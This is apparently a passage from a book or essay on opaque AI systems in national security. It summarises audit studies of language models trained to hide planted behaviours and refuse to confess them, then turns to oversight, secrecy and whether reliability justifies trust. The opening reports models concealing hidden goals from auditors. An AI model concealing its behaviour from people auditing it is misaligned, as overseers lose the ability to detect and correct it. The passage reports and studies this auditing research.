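For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained further not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without an additional tool, and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each model and tool, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

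| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many text fragments for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Five internal tools on average, on the models easiest to audit | 46.9%, against 40.2% without them |

On the models with the strongest training against confession, the internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The best method produced a greater variety of prompts than the investigator came up with on its own, and it did not look inside the model.

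In individual cases the internal tools made a large difference. For example, one group of models was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable topics, and in 15 with a helper model that supplied opening words for the target's answers.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. Investigators often neglected the tool, chased false leads it suggested, or saw a relevant clue but failed to form the right hypothesis. A better investigator might therefore get more from the same tools. The models were also artificial, and brief training on one behaviour can leave traces that are easier to find than those of a fault that arose gradually.

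*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with planted biases in a medical setting. The audits found racial biases more often than gender biases, and gender biases more often than age biases. The more often a model stated its bias, the more likely an audit without internal tools was to find it (rank correlation 0.79). Such an audit is therefore weakest against faults the model never mentions, which staff reading its explanations would also miss.

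These audits looked for faults in chatbots, but the naval staff wants to know what sets off its warnings. Once an audit suggests that tanker movements do, the staff can test this without opening the system, by replaying old data with those movements removed. If the warnings disappear, the staff knows what it has to disguise.

### The double black box

A secret agency might carry out none of these tests, and outsiders would not know. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this the double black box. She explains in Just Security, a legal affairs site, that classification already hides national security decisions from most people who might check them. When an agency uses opaque AI, even its own officials cannot fully understand how they reached a decision.

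Deeks expanded the argument in a 2025 book, excerpted in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*. A government lawyer can ask a human analyst what he relied on, but may be unable to find out what an algorithm weighed or whether the agency obtained its training data lawfully. Engineers in effect make policy when they decide which errors matter most. AI also makes responsibility harder to assign. Outsiders may not know whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried out a drone strike, and they would also have to work out whether the operator, the agency or a contractor caused a mistake.

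The officials who might ask questions often do not know enough to ask them. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, interviewed officials who freely admitted they did not understand basic concepts. Deeks also thinks Congress as a whole knew far too little about AI before mid-2023.

Her remedy is to use many reviewers at once, including inspectors general, the watchdogs who work inside American agencies. They can normally see secret records, so they could check that an agency sealed its predictions and scored all of them. But they depend on the people they inspect. The defense secretary can block some investigations on national security grounds, though he has to tell Congress. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general on one night in January 2025.

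Deeks suggests that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modelled on the one for covert action, or at least require regular reports on its use. She also proposes a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Legislators could ask how many warnings a system gave, how many were checked for accuracy and how many proved right, without understanding how the system works. They would need all three numbers, because the number that proved right means little without the other two.

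Outside evaluators with security clearances could do the technical work. Cofone notes that auditors already examine commercial systems under confidentiality agreements, and that an agency can disclose error rates without revealing how a system works. A small team adds little risk of a leak. In the die game, five evaluators, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the secret in a year, would lower the value of the source from 5.77 to 5.74. In the version where the penalty for an error is 15, a staff that wrongly thought its source infallible lost 1.73 on average, so the evaluators would not have to discover much to justify the risk.

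Cofone distrusts the common excuse for secrecy that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. He argues that gaming is a danger only when people can easily change what the system measures without really improving their standing. A borrower who pays his bills on time to raise his credit score really is a better risk. But an enemy who sends out tankers on the wrong day to mislead a warning system meets all of Cofone's conditions. Secrecy about the pattern that triggers a warning is therefore easier to justify than secrecy about the error rate.

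### Whether hiding the system protects it

Security engineers have long held that hiding how a system works makes it less safe, because fewer honest people look for its flaws. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, October 2026) gave this view a mathematical basis. In its model, honest researchers report flaws and attackers exploit them. Each chooses whether to search an open system, which costs nothing to examine, or a closed one, which costs something.

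Suppose a searcher has a 0.9 chance of being first to find a flaw in the closed system, where he has few rivals, and a 0.4 chance in the open one. Examining the closed system takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of value, and examining the open one takes none. A flaw is worth 1.5 units to a researcher and 4 to an attacker. The researcher chooses the open system because he expects 0.6 from it and only 1.35 − 1 = 0.35 from the closed one. The attacker chooses the closed system because he expects 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 from it and only 1.6 from the open one. The extra effort deters the researcher, who would have helped, but not the attacker.

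Park and Park prove that, under certain conditions, attackers are more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one:

- attackers tend to gain more from a flaw than researchers do, especially among the most strongly motivated;
- the closed system costs more to examine but is not impenetrable;
- there are enough searchers.

If one in five searchers is an attacker, the number of searchers that guarantees the result ranges from 6 to 4,303 in the paper's calculations. It is highest when the two groups have nearly the same rewards, the closed system is expensive to examine and skill matters a lot. These are cautious upper limits, so the true numbers are probably lower. The proof also requires that examining the open system be free for at least some researchers.

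Their model concerns flaws that an owner can repair. If a researcher publishes that a naval system reacts to tankers, the owner has no simple repair and the enemy learns the pattern. A secret system may also have only a few people examining it, so the result need not apply. The effect of cost still applies. If an agency gave cleared researchers access and paid the cost of 1 in the example, the researchers would expect 1.35 from the closed system and choose it. The agency would then get honest testers without opening the system to its enemies.

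### Whether reliability is enough

Even a staff with a long, honest record would not know why its system had issued tonight's warning. Philosophers disagree about whether it needs to know. Ross argues in *AI and the expert* (2022) that people already rely on reasoning they cannot follow when they accept a doctor's diagnosis or leave home because of a hurricane forecast. She builds on the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that a layperson who cannot assess an expert's evidence can still have good reason to believe that the expert has good evidence.

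Ross would allow an opaque system to make serious decisions only if nobody has done the task on the same scale by transparent means, transparent systems cannot do it equally well, and nobody can explain the system satisfactorily in the time available. The benefits must also outweigh the harm from failure. She notes that many systems already in use would not meet these conditions.

The comparison with experts depends on institutions that license them and can revoke their licenses. Ross concedes that AI has no long history of this kind, and she suggests counting epochs, or complete passes through the training data, as a substitute for time. That seems a poor substitute, because each further pass repeats the same examples, while a doctor's years in practice bring new patients whose outcomes other people can see.

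Ross also suggests building several independent systems and trusting them when they agree. If the chance of an attack is 50 percent and two systems are each right 80 percent of the time, the probability rises to 94 percent when both predict an attack, as long as their errors are independent. Ross therefore asks for systems with different designs and data, but a navy with only one good set of intercepts would struggle to provide different data.

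An expert also differs from an opaque system in that someone with the right training can examine her reasoning. A doctor cannot make hers clear to every patient, but another doctor can question it, just as an Ultra representative could question Bletchley.

Critics of opaque systems think that relying on the comparison means giving up on explanation too soon. Ross cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that if a black box can find a useful pattern, an interpretable model might find it too. She had not yet found a high-stakes use that required a black box. The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that decisions that can seriously harm people must not rest on improper considerations, and that nobody can make sure of this without an explanation. Even a very accurate targeting system might be using ethnicity or family ties as a shortcut, and a record of successes would not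 reveal that. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues, by contrast, that models built to explain themselves can be just as opaque in how they function, so demanding an explanation may produce only the appearance of one.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, take a middle position. They hold that by default a commander should not use an opaque system, but that she should consider it if doing without it would exhaust her capacity for sound judgment. They treat this capacity as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up and rest restores. Even then, she should first look for a predictable system or a subordinate with time to spare. If she has to use the opaque system, she should restrict it, for example to intercepting incoming missiles within a set area and period.

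Some people believe that operators can get to know a system without understanding how it works internally, as a handler gets to know an animal. Commanders who are not honest enough to recognise their own limits should not have such systems.

The advice suits a crew intercepting missiles better than a naval staff, because the crew sees within seconds whether the system was right and so can learn when to distrust it. The naval staff seldom finds out, so it would have very little evidence for judging the system. The rule also relies on a commander's assessment of her own fatigue, which is likely to be least accurate when she is most tired. And an army can create the overload that justifies using the system, as the hurried timetable before the Minab strike did.

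Refusing every unexplained output would throw away good warnings, though it would avoid these problems. In the convoy example, a staff that refused a system with 0.95 reliability would give up 32.5 each time. Refusal is easier to defend when errors do great harm. With L at 1,000, each use of a system that is right 90 percent of the time loses 10 on average, so a staff that knows only its overall record should reject it.

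A little explanation can change that answer. Suppose that 80 of the system's 100 outputs rest on recent records and are right 98 percent of the time, while the other 20 rest on old records and are right 58 percent of the time. Overall reliability is still 90 percent. Staff who can tell the two groups apart will act only on the 80, gaining 98 − 20 = 78 on each, or 6,240 in all. To do so, they need only the date of the records behind each output, which a designer can have the system display even if nobody can follow the rest of the computation.
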